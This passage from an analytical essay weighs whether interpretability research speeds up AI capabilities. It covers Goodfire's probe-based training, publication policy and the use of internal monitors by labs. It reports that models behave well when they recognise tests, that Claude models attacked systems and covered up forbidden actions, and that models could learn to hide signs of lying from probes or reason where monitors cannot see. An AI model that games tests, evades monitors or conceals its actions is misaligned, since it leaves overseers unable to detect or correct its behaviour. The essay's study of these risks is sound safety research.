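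The case that this gate would not have been tried without interpretability research is weaker. Yang and colleagues put a gate on the output of their layers, following a 2023 design called RetNet. Neither design uses the standard attention that produces sinks, so designers had other reasons to like output gates. Someone would probably have tried the same gate on ordinary attention even without knowing about sinks. Its benefit in K3 is also hard to isolate, because Moonshot changed several other parts of the model at once.

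### Choosing what a model learns

In the cases so far, interpretability research contributed an idea and engineers did the remaining work. Goodfire wants to use interpretability tools inside the training process, an approach it calls "intentional design" in its February 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. This would make the link between interpretability and capabilities much harder to deny.

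Suppose a company trains a model on text in which someone solves maths problems while talking like a pirate. The model gets better at maths but also starts to talk like a pirate, because ordinary training reinforces everything in the text that helps to predict it. Goodfire splits each training update into parts that people can label. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into separate features, such as one for arithmetic and one for pirate talk, and then calculates how strongly the update would affect each feature. A person, or another model with written instructions, could then choose to keep the maths and leave out the pirate talk.

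Deleting the pirate part of the update doesn't work, because the model learns another way to represent pirate talk. Goodfire says other algorithms avoid this by following the principle of not fighting backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how each parameter should change. The essay acknowledges that the pirate is a toy example. A company could instead write maths solutions in plain English, or show the model matched pairs with and without the pirate. Goodfire claims its method has the advantage of working on each example during training without extra data.

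If that advantage holds for harder skills, it is a capability gain. Goodfire expects models to learn from fewer examples and hopes for "a dramatically better return to scale", which would mean stronger models from the same amount of computing. So far its techniques shape only fairly simple behaviours and small circuits.

The company's main early result concerns hallucinations. Goodfire published *Features as Rewards* on 11 February 2026, and the essay outlines the method. A probe, which is a small classifier, checks a model's internal activity for signs that a statement is made up. Its output becomes the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more common. The danger is that the model could learn to hide the signs while still making things up. Goodfire therefore runs the probe on a frozen copy of the model, because training can't change how the copy represents what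 the model writes.

According to the essay, the method removed hallucinations well and held up over billions of tokens of training. The probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model itself, which surprised the company. That is encouraging, but even with a frozen copy, the model could still learn to write falsehoods that the copy represents as true. Whether anyone should train on internal signals that might otherwise serve as a safety check is a separate question.

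Reducing hallucinations can make a model safer, more capable or both, depending on what replaces them. If a model says "I don't know" where it used to invent a court case, its users are safer, but it can't answer any more legal questions than before. If it gives the right answer because training got it to use information it had already learned, that is the kind of unhobbling plex described. Saying "I don't know" can also make a model more capable at long tasks, since a coding agent that invents a function name early on may waste hours of work and fail to finish. A useful evaluation would therefore count correct answers and completed tasks as well as false statements.

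### How the cases compare

| Case | Inspiration from interpretability | Measured gain | Adoption in leading models | Counterfactual need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H3 and Hyena | Explicit | Better than earlier alternatives to attention, in small models | None found under their own names | Moderate: the recall task dates from 2016 |
| Hybrids from Mamba to Kimi K3 | Explicit in Mamba, fainter afterwards | Large savings on long texts | Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | Weak: most of the parts are older |
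| Gated attention | Plausible | Hard to isolate in K3 | Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | Weak: similar gates were already in use |
| Goodfire's hallucination training | Built into the method | Fewer hallucinations | No known use | Strong for the method, weaker for the result |

Kimi K3 is a leading open model, but its designers could probably have built it without anyone studying induction heads. Goodfire's method could not exist without interpretability, but no leading model is known to use it. Labs also have other ways to reduce hallucinations, so Goodfire's result would be a major contribution only if its probe worked much better than those or cost much less.

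This evidence supports Gao's claim that interpretability has not made major counterfactual contributions to capabilities, at least in models whose designs are public. Habryka is right that the research influenced people who build models. The hybrids come closest to a counterexample to Gao's claim, because they have a documented link to interpretability and are used in an important model. But someone would still have to show that Mamba or its successors would have arrived much later without the work on induction heads.

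## Is interpretability research net positive even if it helps capabilities?

Suppose Gao is wrong and interpretability does bring powerful AI closer. The research could still be worth doing if it removes more risk than the lost time adds. It is net positive if

R > m × h

R is the number of percentage points by which the research lowers the chance of catastrophe. The research also brings dangerous AI forward by m months, and each lost month raises that chance by h percentage points.

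This example of the test uses invented numbers. If interpretability research removes 0.5 points of risk, and each month by which it speeds up capabilities adds 0.1 points, the research breaks even at a five-month speedup. A three-month speedup would add only 0.3 points, so the research would be net positive, but a six-month speedup would add 0.6 points and make it net negative.

Most of the argument is about R and m. Gao thinks m has been close to zero so far, in which case almost any safety benefit is enough. plex thinks m could be large and doubts that R is large, because of the sharp left turn. People rarely discuss h, though it matters just as much. One of the few estimates comes from a commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, a LessWrong post from April 2023, who guessed that publishing norms could change the speed of capabilities research by about 10%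 and the chance of human extinction by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. If dangerous AI is five years away, 10% is about six months, so h would be between 0.02 and 0.17 percentage points per month.

Many people in the industry would probably give a higher figure now. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that a wave of incidents with misaligned models and faster progress have convinced a number of researchers and company leaders that AI development should slow down soon. Cotra also says that the science of this risk is at an early stage and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. So nobody can say how much h may have risen.

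### If the field succeeds

Nate Soares supports interpretability research, and in 2023 he didn't think it was close to any insight that would significantly improve capabilities. But in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, he warns that if the field makes enough progress to matter, it will start "stumbling across serious capabilities improvements before it saves us".

Interpretability research only helps to the extent that it reduces risk before dangerous AI arrives. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it brings dangerous AI three months closer but has removed only 0.1 points of risk by then. It has then done harm, even if another five years of the same research would have more than made up for it.

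A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* goes further, arguing that alignment and capabilities are "all one tech tree", like the branching chart of inventions in a strategy game. The commenter imagines a tool that explains AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, so well that a programmer could write the same algorithm by hand. Such a tool would probably lead to large capability gains. A much weaker tool would be safe to publish, but it wouldn't help much with alignment either. Similarly, physicists could not have learned the quantum mechanics needed for reactors without also learning the part needed for bombs.

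This doesn't by itself make the research net negative. If R and m rise in proportion, a field that passes the test when it is weak also passes when it is strong. If both numbers in the first example double, the research removes 1 point and adds 0.6. The argument counts against the research only if the commenter is also right that aiming a powerful system is harder than building one, because then the capability gains come first, as Soares expects.

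The lack of major capability gains so far is only weak evidence against Soares, because he expects them to come as interpretability research succeeds. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* suggests that the tools may lag too far behind current models to help anyone. It also points out that a few findings have most of the impact, so a researcher who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one. A commenter on Soares's post notes that trial and error gets more expensive as models get larger, which could lead more capabilities researchers to look to interpretability for ideas.

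### Segerie's change of mind

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued that simpler methods would usually do the same safety work better, and that capabilities researchers would find interpretability results easier to use than safety researchers would. An engineer can immediately measure whether a finding makes a model faster, but has no comparable way to measure whether it makes the model safer.

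Segerie's example is the logit lens, a technique for reading a model's provisional answer partway through its layers. Segerie says it was used in practice to make models answer faster, not to detect deception. But the paper describing this speedup doesn't cite the logit lens, as Segerie admits, so the idea may have arisen independently.

Segerie also thought that interpretability could give people a false sense of control and help labs look responsible while they raced ahead. It was taking up a lot of talent, too. At ARENA, an AI safety training programme, 14 of the 16 final projects in June 2023 were about interpretability. The simple test doesn't account for what those students could have done instead. If other work would have reduced risk more, they should have done that, even if their interpretability projects were net positive.

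Segerie later reviewed these claims and put the chance of having been right about the harm at only 10% to 30%. Interpretability still hadn't boosted capabilities much, and it seemed easier to use these tools to delete an ability from a model than to add one. Segerie did not rule out that interpretability could one day lead to a new kind of AI that learns from far less data. Segerie was also more impressed by the tools than before, but still couldn't name a practical task, outside toy models, where mechanistic interpretability did better than older techniques.

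### Publication and research closure

The simplest reply to Soares is that interpretability has far fewer researchers than capabilities. A paper that helps both groups equally could speed up interpretability a great deal while barely affecting capabilities. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed the Google DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, says interpretability has grown from a handful of people to hundreds in five years, which is still a small number.

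This reply is right about interpretability itself. If a paper speeds up interpretability by 1% and capabilities by 0.1%, researchers will understand models better by the time dangerous AI arrives. But people who work on regulation, computer security or other kinds of alignment get no help from the paper and have slightly less time. The reply is therefore most convincing to someone who thinks understanding models is the main bottleneck.

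In a comment on Soares's post, the LessWrong user 1a3orn makes a different case for openness, arguing that people underestimate the harm secrecy does because they imagine that one big insight will solve interpretability. Interpretability research also produces tools, and tools improve because thousands of people use them, complain about them and make small changes, as happened with cars and with software libraries for training neural networks. 1a3orn would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner in exchange for a world where anyone can easily look inside their models, and does. At the invented rate of 0.1 points of risk a month, that trade would lower risk only if the tools removed more than 0.6 points.

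Helping capabilities might even benefit safety in one way, because if understandable models work better or sell better, companies have a reason to keep them understandable. Without that advantage, companies may give up interpretability for any small gain, for example by letting models reason in internal numbers instead of readable English. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* argues that the benefit probably wouldn't last, because engineers would soon modify an understandable design by trial and error. A commenter there adds that a system built from well-understood parts can still be hard to understand as a whole.

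As a compromise, Soares would like research closure, in which a network of people from different organisations share their findings freely with one another and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He would not start with interpretability, since researchers publish far more direct capabilities work, and he accepts that closure would hinder the field's growth, which he considers important. James Payor, who thinks people overestimate the benefits of publishing, wanted most of the research closed already.

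Keeping interpretability research private has obvious drawbacks. Newcomers can't learn from it, academics need publications for their careers, and outsiders can't find its mistakes. An academic at the University of Melbourne commented that colleagues would publish something anyway, and that interpretability papers were better than the capabilities papers they were already writing. Many interpretability researchers also work at scaling labs, and an employee who promised to keep a useful finding from the company's engineers would be in an awkward position.

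*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* recommends a milder version, in which researchers show risky work to a few trusted people and publish the rest. It considers detection techniques, such as probes, fairly safe and foundational insights into how networks work riskier. This policy depends on researchers being able to tell risky work from safe work in advance. The "tech tree" commenter doubts that anyone can, and expects the field to learn which work was risky only years after publication, when it is too late to take a paper back. Nanda, who contributed to the post, thought the choice of project mattered more, and that a researcher whose result would be harmful to publish should probably have worked on something else.

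Soares's version also has a timing problem, because somebody has to notice when the field has become dangerous. Lucius, a contributor, wanted researchers to set up confidentiality agreements and vetting early so that they wouldn't have to build trust near the end, when time is most precious. A group that shares findings informally can start using such agreements before it has any findings that it needs to keep secret.

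### Training on the check

In 2026 researchers also argued about a harm that would reduce R. Developers hope to use interpretability as a held-out check, which means training a model without it and then looking inside the model for signs of deception. If they also use those signs in training, a clean result could mean either that the model has become honest or that it has learned to be dishonest in a way the tool doesn't detect. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* had warned of this in 2023 as "leaking the alignment test set", and Goodfire's plans made the question urgent.

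Nanda thinks researchers should study the technique rather than treat it as forbidden. Developers will need to train models for strange situations in which good behaviour is hard to specify from the outside. It may be easier to specify from the inside, for example by checking whether a model acted well only because it thought someone was watching. All training pushes a model towards some imperfect stand-in for what people want, and Nanda sees no reason in principle to accept behaviour as a stand-in but not internal activity. Experiments can settle whether training spoils the check, and for which tools. He also notes that interpretability hasn't yet been shown to work as a check, and he doesn't trust any existing lie detector.

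His critics answer that training on internals is different because it leaves developers with nothing else to check. A developer who trains on behaviour can still read the model's written reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can still look at the internals. The critics also expect labs to adopt any technique that makes a better product unless somebody has already shown that it does damage. They think labs should instead have to show that a technique does no damage before adopting it.

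Nanda replied that interpretability is a collection of tools, and that training on one may leave others intact. He also thought scaling labs were unlikely to adopt the technique soon because it would complicate their training systems, but a critic estimated that the engineering would take a few days at most.

Tom McGrath of Goodfire proposes training models with some interpretability tools and testing them with others. This division suits the practical requirements, since a training tool runs constantly and must use little compute, while a developer can take the time to examine the finished model slowly and thoroughly before release. McGrath calls this and every other solution hypothetical, and says that developers would have to test it extensively before using it on a frontier model. He also sees a limit to how independent the tools can be, because the most successful ones so far share an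 assumption about how networks represent information. If a model learned to violate that assumption, several tools might fail at once.

Goodfire's hallucination result doesn't settle the question, because the held-out check is most valuable for models that are trying to hide something, and a model that makes up a court case isn't necessarily doing that.

### What the labs now use it for

The value of R is easier to judge than it was in 2023, because the labs have begun to use interpretability on real safety problems. They have also lowered their ambitions. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their Google DeepMind team had stopped trying to reverse engineer whole networks. They were disappointed with progress, and most existing techniques struggled with large models that act as agents and reason at length. The team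 would now choose specific safety problems, try the simplest method first, and measure whether it worked. They still called full reverse engineering "one bet among several" and did not ask the whole field to give it up.

Their main example comes from Anthropic. In the company's usual alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team found a pattern of internal activity associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted this pattern while the model worked, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases.

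This is good evidence that interpretability can correct a misleading safety test on a leading model. Nanda and colleagues warn that it is hard to be sure whether such behaviour comes from removing the model's suspicion or from a side effect of tampering with the model. Finding misalignment also reduces risk only if the company acts on it.

The team derived the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years on, did no better than this very simple method. Nanda and colleagues concluded that autoencoders are useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but don't justify so much of the field's effort.

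Anthropic has since made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work and toward research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of this work is investigating incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. The company needed to know what the model had been "thinking" and what in its situation had led to the decision.

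The other part is monitoring. Developers have relied on reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, but newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The British government's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops. A monitor that reads a model's internal activity is more useful if the written reasoning becomes less informative.

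Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of the new approach, gives one reason for caution: the text can describe thoughts the model never had, and nobody can trace which part of the activity produced it.

### Does near-term work cost less time?

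Near-term safety work probably has a better ratio of benefit to acceleration than trying to understand everything. Lindsey's team learned something important about Sonnet 4.5 from two prompts and a subtraction, and found nothing that would obviously help an engineer design a better network. This work needs very little of the deep understanding that the "tech tree" argument is about.

Interpretability research can also speed up capabilities in other ways. An investigation that explains why an agent broke into a computer may also show how to train a more dependable agent, which customers will want. A lab with a good monitor could decide to release a model sooner or give it more freedom. But evidence of misalignment can slow a lab down. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the recent incidents. If interpretability findings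 contributed to decisions like that, m could even be negative.

But the benefits may not last. A monitor that works on next year's models might fail on the much stronger systems that worry plex, and researchers who plan only 18 months ahead are unlikely to prepare for those systems. A commenter on *a pragmatic vision for interpretability* adds that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for how they will be useful. Newton could hardly have predicted what people would do with mechanics before he had worked it out.

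The ambitious programme may also recover. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that networks had looked tangled largely because of weak tools and fixable flaws in early networks. If that is right, deep understanding is closer than Google DeepMind and Anthropic assumed when they changed course, and so is the situation Soares described.
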